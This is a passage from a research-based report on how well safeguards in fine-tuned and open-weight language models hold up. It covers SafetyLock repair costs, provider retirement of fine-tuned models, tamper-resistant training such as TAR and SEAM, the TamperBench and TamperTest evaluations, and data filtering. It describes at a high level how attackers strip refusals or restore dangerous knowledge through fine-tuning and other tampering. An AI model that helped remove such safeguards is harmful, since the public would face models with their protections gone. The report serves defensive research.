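| DPO (training on pairs of better and worse answers) | 7,622 seconds | About 21,200 hours, or 2.4 years |
| Refusal training | 779 seconds | About 2,160 hours, or 90 days |
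| SafetyLock | 0.01 seconds | 100 seconds |

These totals assume every checkpoint has 8 billion weights, each repair works the first time, and one machine like the one in the experiment does all the work. Larger models would take longer. The work is easy to divide, so a hundred such machines could finish the DPO repairs in about nine days. But each would need a graphics processor, because DPO took 45 GB of additional graphics memory. Refusal training took 38 GB, and SafetyLock took none. Finding SafetyLock's directions in the original model takes two to ten minutes, longer than applying them to all 10,000 copies.

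The provider then has to find out whether the repairs worked. Repeating Zhu and colleagues' test with 330 harmful requests for every checkpoint means writing and grading 3.3 million answers. The total time for repairing and testing, leaving out the grading, is

$$T = N\,(r + n\,t)$$

where $N$ is the number of checkpoints, $r$ the repair time for one of them, $n$ the number of test requests and $t$ the time the model needs to write an answer. Zhu and colleagues give an inference time of 0.97 seconds for the locked model. If that is the time for one answer, the 330 answers take about 320 seconds per checkpoint, and the whole test takes about 890 hours.

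The lock takes 0.01 seconds and the test about 320, or about 32,000 times as long. A server that handles many requests at once would narrow the gap but not come close to closing it. Refusal training, by contrast, takes 779 seconds, more than twice as long as the test, and DPO takes about 24 times as long as the test. On these figures, testing takes longer than the repair only for methods that finish in less than about five minutes, as SafetyLock, Antidote and HyperSafe all do.

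A thorough test would run all 330 requests in their plain form and with each of the four kinds of manipulative prompt that Zhu and colleagues tried, which would take 16.5 million answers. Their check for needless refusals, on 500 ordinary instructions, would add another 5 million. If OpenAI tested all three checkpoints that a job can leave behind, these numbers would triple. The extra testing would not change the time it takes to apply the lock.

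Even a perfect score on 330 requests leaves some doubt. A model that gives harmful answers to 0.9% of such requests still has about a 5% chance of getting a perfect score. If all 10,000 checkpoints were like that, around 500 would look safe. The test can also block customers from using safe models, since automatic graders tend to overrate harm. If all 10,000 checkpoints were safe and the test wrongly failed one in a hundred, it would block 100 of them.

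A provider can avoid some of this work. Testing a random sample of a few hundred checkpoints would show whether a new lock works in general, though it would probably miss the one model that an attacker has prepared. The provider can also postpone testing models that nobody is using. Azure already deletes deployments after 15 idle days, so it could test a stored checkpoint when the customer wants to deploy it again.

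### Stable behaviour and new locks

Customers build software around the way a model behaves. The database firm relies on its model to write queries in a format that its other programs can read, and a small change could break the product. But the provider will sometimes have to change the model to keep it safe. If someone finds a prompt that gets past SafetyLock, the provider has to adjust the correction in every copy and retest them all. With one new attack a month, the plain test alone would need almost 40 million graded answers a year.

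A safety lock also needs to be tested for its effect on ordinary tasks. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, SafetyLock lowered the share of normal responses to ordinary instructions by 1.3 percentage points. For a customer with a million requests a month, the same drop would mean 13,000 fewer normal responses each month. The average also doesn't show how the effect differs between customers, and a correction that hardly affects one task may seriously damage performance on another.

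The provider can't easily check this itself, since the customer knows best what a good answer looks like. When OpenAI retires a model, it advises customers to run representative requests through the old model and its replacement and compare the results before switching. Each customer would need to make the same comparison for a new lock. OpenAI is closing its own evaluation tools on 30 November 2026 and directing customers to an outside one, Promptfoo.

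Microsoft's privacy rules add to the repeated work. After the safety test, Azure keeps only the verdict on whether the model can be deployed. If a new attack appears later, Microsoft can't look up which models barely passed and would have to run the test again.

Changes to the safety test can disrupt customers' work even when the model stays the same. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer was fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analyses. The model failed the test, so the customer retrained on an older dataset whose model had passed, using the same settings and random seed, and the new model failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem from recurring, but didn't explain the cause. In the thread about rejected files, a customer complained of spending time and money on a dataset that OpenAI blocked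 a month later.

These complaints from individual customers illustrate what a provider risks when it tightens its checks, though not how common the problem is. The provider could keep the old lock on existing models and use the new one only for new models, but every existing model would then remain open to the new attack. Announcing the change six months ahead would give customers time to prepare, but it would also leave existing models vulnerable during that time.

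The online version of SafetyLock is a partial solution, because the provider can adjust its strength for each customer. The provider could temporarily weaken the lock for a customer whose product breaks. But the provider would have to keep track of thousands of settings, and a hostile customer could claim that the lock had broken something.

Moving a customised model to a newer original is an even bigger change. Google Cloud documents a command that takes a model tuned on an older original and tunes a newer one to replace it. For the move from Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 1.5, the new model takes over the old one's endpoint by default, so the customer's software sends requests to the same address but gets responses from a different model. A provider using SafetyLock would have to find new safety directions for the new original, then lock and test every customised version again.

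### OpenAI winds down fine-tuning

A provider can avoid this work by ending the service. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told customers that it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning, in which customers start training jobs themselves. The November 2026 version of its retirement list gives three dates.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
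| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer create jobs |
| 6 January 2027 | Remaining customers can no longer create jobs |

Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI shuts down the models they are based on. OpenAI has scheduled o4-mini and the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for removal on 23 October 2026. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and their fine-tuned versions will follow on 14 January 2027. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 just before the January training deadline can use the result for little more than a week.

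These eight models include all four that the Future of Life Institute listed as open to fine-tuning at OpenAI in 2025. Unless OpenAI has fine-tunable models that are not on its retirement list, little of the self-serve programme will be left after mid-January. But OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date.

OpenAI gives no reason for the decision. When it separately announced the retirement of a group of older models in April 2026, it said it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier to choose the right model. One customer guessed in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* that the company might be saving money. Another, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, asked whether the money and computing time spent on a customised GPT-4.1 mini would now be wasted. The burden of testing thousands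 of models could have played a part, but there is no evidence that it did.

OpenAI used to keep fine-tuned models running after retiring their base models more often than it does now. When it retired two early versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo in September 2024, models that customers had already fine-tuned from them kept working. But in January 2024, it had switched off every model made with its first fine-tuning API and told customers to train new ones.

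Microsoft is keeping fine-tuned versions of the same models for longer. Under a June 2026 schedule, it will retire fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on 1 October 2027 and those of GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2027, each a year after Azure retires the original model. Existing customers can keep training new versions until at least April 2027. Microsoft used this as a selling point in February, when it invited OpenAI's fine-tuning customers to bring their training data to Azure.

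Customers will be able to run a customised GPT-4.1 on Microsoft's Azure for about nine months after OpenAI stops serving it. Only OpenAI and a host it chose hold the weights, but each company decides separately on tests, filters and retirement. A lock that OpenAI developed for GPT-4.1 would protect Azure's customers only if Microsoft applied it too.

Google ties a customised model's retirement more closely to that of the original. A month before a Gemini model retires, Google Cloud blocks new access to it, including for tuning, and after the retirement date nobody can use it. In April 2026, Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* gave 16 October 2026 as the retirement date for the three main Gemini 2.5 models. A customer posting as Cristobal noted in *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model* that a tuned version of Gemini 2.0 Flash had the same expiry date as the original,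 and asked whether every retirement would mean tuning a new model and paying again. The reply said only that the tuned model was still supported and that the policy could change.

Retiring altered models is the most complete use of a provider's control. It removes them for every user at once, including any with a hidden trigger that no test has found, and the provider never has to lock or test them again. But retirement also removes harmless models, and a firm that has rebuilt its product twice to meet a provider's retirement schedule has a good reason to fine-tune an open-weight model instead. No provider can retire an open-weight model, or lock it if it loses its refusals.

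## Safeguards trained to survive fine-tuning

A developer has to build any protection for an open-weight model into the weights before release, and that protection has to survive training the developer can't see or control. Researchers measure this tamper resistance by how much effort it takes to undo the safeguard.

### The cost of removing a safeguard

Removing a safeguard through fine-tuning takes training steps, suitable data, computing power and skill, and it can make the model less useful. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), an early proposal, aimed to increase the computing power, data and talent needed to adapt a public model to a harmful task. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume that an attacker won't use a significant fraction of the computing power that the original training took, because with that much the attacker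 could instead train a model without safeguards.

Most published results are reported in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once based on a batch of examples. Steps are a convenient but imprecise unit because batch sizes differ. Most of Tamirisa and colleagues' test attacks use batches of 64, so 500 steps process 32,000 examples, counting repeats. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) uses batches of 8, so 500 steps process only 4,000.

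A model can resist manipulative prompts without being tamper-resistant. Tamirisa and colleagues tried prompt-based attacks on five models before and after fine-tuning them on harmful conversations. One model had a defence called representation rerouting, which disrupts the activations behind harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, 1.4% of the attacks on it succeeded. Afterwards 84.8% did, the highest rate of the five. For a model with TAR, the researchers' own method, the success rate rose from 31.4%, the highest of the five before fine-tuning, to 63.9%, the lowest afterwards.

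Unlike a post-hoc lock, a tamper-resistant safeguard is in every copy from the start, even those of people who don't want it, as long as the developer never publishes an unprotected version. But the developer gets only one attempt, because once someone learns to remove the safeguard, it stays removable in every copy.

### How TAR works

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), developed by Tamirisa and colleagues, prepares a model for tampering by repeatedly attacking it during training. It uses ideas from meta-learning to find starting weights from which the model learns harmful tasks badly. Meta-learning is normally used to find starting weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly.

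They begin by installing an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to resist tampering. To restrict dangerous knowledge, they train the model's activations for hazardous text towards fixed random numbers. To protect refusals, they start from a model that already has refusal training. They then repeat four steps:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
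2. Test the attacked copy on harmful data that the simulated attacker did not train on, and calculate which change to its weights would make the attack less successful.
3. Calculate which change to the current weights would preserve the model's ordinary abilities.
4. Apply both changes to the current weights, discard the attacked copy and start again. This is the outer loop.

The researchers went through the outer loop 750 times for dangerous knowledge and 100 times for refusals. In symbols, they look for the weights $\theta$ that solve

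$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\, D_{\text{TR}})\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\ L_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\, D_{\text{retain}})$$

$\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over many such attacks. The tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the attack has worked, as measured on the harmful dataset $D_{\text{TR}}$. The retain loss $L_{\text{retain}}$ is high when the model predicts the harmless text in $D_{\text{retain}}$ badly, or when its activations for that text have moved away from their values before the loop began. The numbers $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ set how much each goal counts. The aim is to find weights that are useful now and still safe after an attack.

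Step 2 finds a change for the attacked copy, but step 4 applies it to the weights before the attack. To do this exactly, the researchers would have to trace how each original weight influences 64 rounds of training, which may not be feasible. Instead, they approximate by treating the attack as a fixed shift, so that a change that helps the attacked copy helps the original equally.

Suppose a model had a single weight, currently 2, and was safest if that weight was 5 after an attack. An attack adds 1, leaving the weight at 3, which is too low, so TAR raises the original weight, say to 2.4. If the attack added 1 again, the weight would end at 3.4. A real attack wouldn't add exactly 1 to the new weight, so TAR simulates a new attack every time.

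The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ matters a great deal. The 2022 proposal maximised the attacker's own training loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on dangerous knowledge, the simulated attacker did badly in the first few steps and then recovered. They got better results by maximising entropy, which is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. Llama-3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is $\ln(128{,}256) \approx 11.76$. A model at that maximum guesses at random on hazardous text. By the end of training, the simulated attacks were failing at every step. For refusals, the researchers used the loss from direct preference optimisation, which is low if the attacked model still favours refusal over compliance.

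TAR takes a lot of computing power to train because it simulates attacks. The developer runs 64 attack steps in each of 750 rounds, about 48,000 in total, and the researchers needed eight data-centre processors for a model with 8 billion weights. They saved some work by testing the attacked copy at several points during each attack, so that one 64-step run also stands in for shorter ones. Longer simulated attacks gave longer-lasting protection, so a developer can increase resistance by using more computing power.

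### TAR's own results

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 500 steps with different data and settings. They ran 26 of these attacks on the biology safeguard and 24 on each of the others, then tested the models on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, where random guessing scores 25%. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

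| Protected subject | General knowledge without and with TAR | Dangerous knowledge, undefended model | With TAR, average after attack | With TAR, after the most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3% / 54.7% | 70.5% | 35.2% | 68% |
| Chemistry | 68.2% / 56.5% | 47.8% | 27.1% | 38% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% / 60.7% | 46.4% | 28.6% | 36% |

The averages are much better than those of the four other safeguards in the biology comparison, which ended between 61.3% and 66.0%. But an attacker needs only one attack to work. In biology, TAR kept accuracy at 30% or below in 18 of the 26 attacks, but four others brought it to 60% or more, and the most successful one recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. The tests in chemistry and cybersecurity were easier, which may be why their worst cases look better. The biology tests included attacks with data unlike anything in TAR's training,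 and the researchers couldn't find equally good new data for the other two subjects.

TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning on harmful conversations, the average attack success rate was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The protected model was also worse at conversation, scoring 6.3 instead of 8.1 on a ten-point scale.

The developer can choose how much usefulness to give up for more resistance to attacks. Raising $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ from 1 to 4 lowered average accuracy on dangerous biology after attacks by 4.7 points, from 39.9% to 35.2%, but it also lowered accuracy on general knowledge by 7.8 points, from 62.5% to 54.7%.

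Protection also depends on which attacks the developer simulated. One kind of attack broke early versions of TAR. After the researchers added a variant of it to the inner loop, accuracy following that attack dropped from 58.7% to 29.7%. They take this as a sign that developers can patch such weaknesses, but this only works if developers find them before release.

Honest users can still fine-tune a protected model on unrelated subjects. Training on economics texts raised the biology-protected model's score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on dangerous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, when TAR holds off an attack, the model's general abilities get worse. Tamirisa and colleagues regard that as the attacker's problem, but they warn that an honest user's model could be damaged in the same way if the training data overlaps with the hazardous material.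 For example, a laboratory that fine-tunes a model on virology papers might set off the defence by accident.

### Making harmful training backfire

Some other defences are designed solely to cause the losses that TAR causes as a side effect. *Self-Destructing Models* describes a method called task blocking, which makes a model hard to adapt to a chosen harmful task while preserving its intended use. The paper demonstrates the method on models that analyse text but do not write it.

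SEAM, a method from 2025, applies the idea to chatbots. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe its central term as

$$L_{\text{SD}} = \cos\left(\nabla L_{\text{harmful}},\ \nabla L_{\text{useful}}\right)$$

The two gradients are of the model's loss on harmful answers and its loss on useful ones. Training pushes their cosine towards −1, where they point in opposite directions, so that any step that improves harmful answers makes useful ones worse. If the gradients are exactly opposed and equally long, a small step that lowers the loss on harmful answers by 0.1 raises the loss on useful ones by about 0.1. An attacker could still get the model to comply, but it would then be bad at everything.

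Representation noising, or RepNoise, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes the model's activations instead. It trains the model so that its activations for harmful text resemble random noise, which should leave little harmful information for a later attacker to recover through fine-tuning. In the refusal tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, a Llama-2 model with RepNoise had an attack success rate of 74.5% after harmful fine-tuning, slightly worse than the ordinary Llama-3 model's 72.5%. The two base models differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RepNoise, but it gives no sign of strong resistance.

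### Other researchers test the claims

Xiangyu Qi, who led the 2023 fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, re-examined TAR with a largely different team in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). According to Tamirisa and colleagues, his team found two problems. One was a weakness to certain prompts, which the TAR researchers traced to a good deal of hazardous material in their supposedly harmless training data. The weakness disappeared when they cleaned the data and trained new models.

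The other problem was harder to fix. Over 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, TAR's resistance depended on the order of the attacker's examples. The original tests missed this because a software fault made the program ignore the random seeds the researchers had set, so their test attacks used only orders that had already appeared in TAR's training. Once the fault was corrected, they also saw results vary at 1,000 steps, though protection stayed consistent for 500 steps.

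Zhang's MIT thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), reports a similar inconsistency. TAR made models more resistant, but the same attack succeeded from some random starting points and failed from others.

Luck of this kind raises the attacker's cost but doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker can keep trying and needs only one copy that works. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the expected cost of one success is $c/p$. At a success rate of one in five, that is five times the cost of a single attempt, and ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one success. Researchers usually report resistance as an average over several runs, which makes a safeguard look stronger than it is against an attacker who is willing to keep trying.

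According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences often report that a model withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers test the defences, the best methods last for only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency.

### TamperBench searches for the best attack

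One reason for the gap is that a defence can look good against an attacker who chose poor settings. TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues released in February 2026, therefore searches for the most damaging settings for each model and attack. None of the 21 models it tested withstood every attack, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published defence.

The February summary named one of these defences, Triplet, as a leading one. Triplet trains a model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless text apart. The revised paper, which appeared in August, calls the method CRL and no longer singles it out. Its scores explain why. Under malicious attacks, the model with Triplet averaged 0.85 on StrongREJECT, the same as the undefended model, and its worst score was 0.87, compared with 0.88. It did better after harmless fine-tuning, averaging 0.26 compared with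 the undefended model's 0.35.

TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, the largest improvement among the five. But before any attack, the protected model answered only 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the original. Part of the loss occurred because the model often failed to give the letter of its chosen answer. When Hossain and colleagues had another model judge the meaning of the answers, the score rose only to 24%.

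They also applied seven defences themselves to three models, using the settings from the original papers. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, and the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. Four others changed average harmfulness by no more than 0.04 on the two models with refusal training. TAR helped a little on one model and not at all on the other two.

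The defences had a better chance against a much weaker attack. It ran for at most 64 steps, and only 2% of its data was harmful. A defence called Booster, with settings tuned to this attack, cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, neither of the two tuned defences kept any model's harmfulness below 0.82.

A model can also score low because it lacks ability. After malicious attacks, a Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion weights averaged 0.76, and one with 8 billion averaged 0.84. The two models refused about equally often, but the smaller one's harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. A developer who saw only the overall score might mistake the smaller model's lack of ability for a safeguard.

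### TamperTest measures throughout the attack

Most tests check a model before an attack and again at the end, which hides how long the safeguard lasted. Dahlgren and Muhamed built TamperTest to measure the model every 100 steps. They multiply safety by capability at each step $t$ and add up the results over an attack of $T$ steps, which gives the tamper resistance integral:

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{safety}(t) \times \text{capability}(t)\, dt$$

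Safety is the share of dangerous-biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The published scores lie between 0 and 1, so they are evidently averages over the attack.

A model with a constant capability of 0.6, whose safety falls from 0.7 to 0.3 when its safeguard fails, scores 0.37 if the failure comes after 400 of 500 steps and 0.20 if it comes after 50. A test at the end would give the same result in both cases. Multiplying safety by capability at each step also prevents a model from scoring well by being safe at some steps and capable only at later ones, when it is no longer safe. In the measurements, some models partly recovered during an attack before getting worse again, so the result of a single final test can easily be misleading.

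Of the eleven models compared, Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini scored highest, at 0.358, although it has no special defence against tampering. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully made training data may be the reason. An undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316, and the best of three defended versions of the slightly older Llama 3 scored 0.321. That lead is too small to mean much when each test has only 100 questions. TAR came last with 0.145.

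TAR's safety score of 0.917 is suspiciously high. It means the model answered only about 8% of the dangerous questions correctly, when guessing would get 25%. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers to any question, as its capability score of 0.144 also suggests.

Whether that counts as failure depends on when the model loses the ability. A self-destructing model is meant to lose ability under attack, so TamperTest would give it a lower score for doing what its developer intended. If a model is already much weaker at release, as TAR was in TamperBench, the defence has made it less useful to honest users.

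### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

All of these figures measure resistance to further training, except for one kind of attack in TamperBench. In 2026, Kuo and colleagues raised attack success rates on models protected with TAR or SEAM to between 16% and 96% without any fine-tuning.

So the number of steps that a safeguard survives can't be its tamper resistance, because an attacker will take the cheapest route. If $c(a)$ is the cost of removing the safeguard by method $a$, its resistance is

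$$C = \min_{a}\ c(a)$$

Suppose fine-tuning costs an attacker $10 and another method costs $1. If a defence raises the cost of fine-tuning to $10,000, the attacker can still use the other method for $1. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* therefore calls resistance to fine-tuning alone an incomplete notion of tamper resistance. It reports similar weaknesses in three other models and recommends that developers test for tampering through prompts, internal representations and weights before they release a model.

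Kuo and colleagues attribute the weakness to knowledge that the model retains. TAR and SEAM make the model refuse, but someone can still extract most of what it learned about harmful subjects, unless the developer kept that material out of the training data. When they added one of the new attacks to these defences' training, attack success rates fell by 10% to 20%.

### Whether the cost deters anyone

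A more basic objection from Casper and colleagues is that even if a model withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, running those steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The best methods survive several hundred steps, which would cost even less, so the expense would not deter anyone with a serious plan to do harm.

Besides the price of computing, the most promising barrier to an attacker is the need for data, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether getting the data would be a real obstacle. It probably depends on what the attacker wants to restore. Ten examples were enough to remove the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, and anyone can write ten examples. Restoring expert knowledge takes far more data, which is also harder to find. Tamirisa and colleagues used a private dataset for chemistry and could not get a second one of the same quality, even though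 they are specialists with institutional support. A lone attacker would presumably find it harder.

The need for skill is a weaker barrier. Finding settings that defeat a defence can take dozens of attempts and some understanding of why they fail, which would stop many people who act alone. But others can download the altered model once someone has made and shared it, which also spreads the cost. If removing a safeguard cost $10,000 and 10,000 people used the altered model, the cost would be $1 per user.

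Lost quality is different, because everyone who downloads the altered model gets the damage too. If removing the safeguard left a model much less capable, sharing the file wouldn't give others a capable unprotected model. This deters people only while no comparable model is available without the defence. Someone who wants an uncensored model with 8 billion weights has no reason to struggle with a TAR-protected one when an ordinary Llama of the same size has more knowledge and its refusals can be removed within minutes. However good its method, a single developer has little control over which other models are available.

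These defences may be more useful when the person fine-tuning the model isn't trying to defeat them. Triplet reduced the harm from benign fine-tuning, and Booster did well when only a little of the data was harmful. A company that adapts a downloaded model in good faith would benefit from both. So would the provider of a fine-tuning API, which can limit the number of steps and screen the data. A safeguard that lasts a few hundred steps is more useful to a provider that can stop training before the safeguard fails than to a developer that has published the weights.

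## Leaving dangerous knowledge out, and testing the worst case before release

Training methods that resist tampering leave most of a model's dangerous knowledge in place, so anyone who gets past them has a capable model. A developer can instead keep that knowledge out of the training data. The developer can also attack its own model to find out what other people could turn it into. Both steps have to come before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

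### Refusing and not knowing

A model may fail to explain how to grow a pathogen because it refuses or because it lacks the knowledge. Fine-tuning can remove a refusal far more easily than it can supply missing knowledge.

Ten examples were enough to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals because the model already had the knowledge, and the training only had to change its tendency to refuse. That change carried over to subjects the examples didn't mention. Learning new facts carries over to other subjects much less. A model that learns what one bacterium needs to grow doesn't learn what another needs, so an attacker has to supply text about everything they want the model to know.

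If fine-tuning raises compliance from 5% to 95%, a model that answers 80% of the biology questions correctly goes from 0.04 to 0.76 on Dombrowski and colleagues' measure of effective dangerous capability, while a model that can only guess goes from about 0.01 to 0.24.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. The models all had the same design and trained on 550 billion tokens, so differences between them should come from the filtering.

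The filter has two stages. The first is a word search for key terms, such as "pathogen", which a language model picked out from 24,453 documents about biology that could help someone build a weapon. Documents with fewer than two of these terms pass, and over 90% did. In the second stage, a small classifier removes any remaining documents that it labels as being about the dangerous subject. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training the model.

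O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search caught. This cut 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase, including a lot of harmless science. Their weak filter used the classifier only in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of the documents.

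The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model got half the questions right on the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, so none of the models was competitive with other open models of its size. These tests therefore could not reveal a loss of ability from filtering that appears only in more capable models.

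That biology test was also flawed, because a model could score 46% without knowing any biology by always picking the longest of the four answers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore kept only the 868 questions that at least one of three other models failed to guess from the options alone. They also made a second test in which the model doesn't see the options side by side, and on that test the filtered models scored no better than chance.

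### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, using up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of text on the dangerous subject. They compared the results with two defences applied to a finished model. The first was circuit breaking, which redirects a model's activations for harmful text so that the model can't use them. The second combined circuit breaking with a form of adversarial training. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as models with these defences.

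The difference was even clearer after harmless fine-tuning. When trained on Wikipedia articles, the models with circuit breaking quickly regained their dangerous knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. A customer who fine-tunes a filtered model in good faith can't accidentally restore knowledge that was left out of its training data.

Filtering worked less well against an attack that alters the model's activations directly. This attack was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice test but not on the other test, so the researchers suspect it mostly helped the model guess. Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected the model better than filtering alone.

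O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since each attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. They expect the data to be a bigger obstacle for attackers. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy and its accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous data.

But people can share data as easily as models. O'Brien and colleagues got their 24,453 documents from the makers of the test, who share them with registered researchers. If a dataset of truly dangerous material leaked, it would remove the obstacle for everyone else.

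### Giving the model the missing facts

A model can use a fact in its prompt even if it didn't learn that fact in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but every defence failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstracts.

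This matters because many people now use models with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues themselves reply that a person who can search for the information doesn't need the model to find it. Casper and colleagues are less sure that search makes up for missing knowledge. Human experts search their own subject better than non-experts do, and the same may be true of models, though Casper and colleagues know of no direct test on large ones. If it is true of models, a filtered model with a search tool would still be a worse assistant than one trained on the subject.

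A provider that keeps the weights can make use of this weakness. It could train a model without the dangerous material and connect it to a database of that material for customers it trusts, such as vaccine researchers. Everyone else would get the same model without the database.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to do more than leave knowledge out, by training models on false information about the dangerous subject. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The false documents still contained a lot of biology, which may have helped the models guess.

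### Harms that filtering doesn't reach

Filtering works when an ability depends on particular facts that appear in a small share of the training text. A model doesn't need such facts to write insults or scam messages, or to agree to help with a crime. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that these models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. Other studies found that models trained on text filtered this way were sometimes easier to manipulate through prompts, perhaps because a model must see some harmful text in training to recognise and decline it.

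Even within science, filtering has to cover a broad subject. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that removing a whole domain can give lasting protection, while removing niche topics does not. They leave open whether filtering can limit skills such as hacking, which are closely tied to useful ones. When a model finds a flaw in a program so that the owner can fix it, an intruder could use the same flaw. A developer could remove tutorials on breaking into computers, but a model that programs well could probably work out much of what they contain. Removing programming as well would leave a model that few people want.

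### Does it work on larger models?

Stephen Casper, who led the Deep Ignorance study with Kyle O'Brien, called its result a proof of concept in his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*. Larger models may learn more from the few dangerous documents a filter misses.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found an encouraging trend, though in smaller models (61 million to 1.8 billion weights). They tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered single tokens instead of whole documents, so if an article on farming contains one sentence about a disease, the model can still learn from the rest.

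The researchers measured the effect by estimating how little computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For the largest model, this was about one seven-thousandth of the computing power used to train the filtered model. When they filtered whole documents instead, it was about one thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size.

The fine-tuning results give less reason for confidence. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text each filtered model needed to catch up with the unfiltered one, and compared this with unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. At 1.8 billion weights, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text as the unlearned model, but the document-filtered one needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered documents, and reported a more than tenfold advantage over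 defences added after training. The two studies used different subjects, models and comparison methods, so it is hard to know which figure is more typical. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning to catch up, relative to their original training.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that, for gpt-oss, OpenAI reused a filter from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets by about half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a proprietary OpenAI model of similar general ability that hadn't had the same cut. After training to remove refusals, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. People often see this result as a failure of filtering.

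If twenty documents describe a procedure, halving the dataset leaves ten, which may be enough for a model to learn it. o4-mini is also a separate model, not an unfiltered copy of gpt-oss, so the comparison provides little evidence of what a strict filter would have done. A controlled test on a model of that size would require training it twice, which is expensive, and no such result appears to be public. Several leading developers have mentioned filtering, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the effect.

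### OpenAI attacks its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to find out how dangerous it could become if others modified it. Other developers had reported how often their open models refused harmful requests, which measures only the version they release.

The researchers imagined an attacker who had expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with mild tuning the model kept its general ability. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and in hacking, with competition-style practice challenges.

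| Compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
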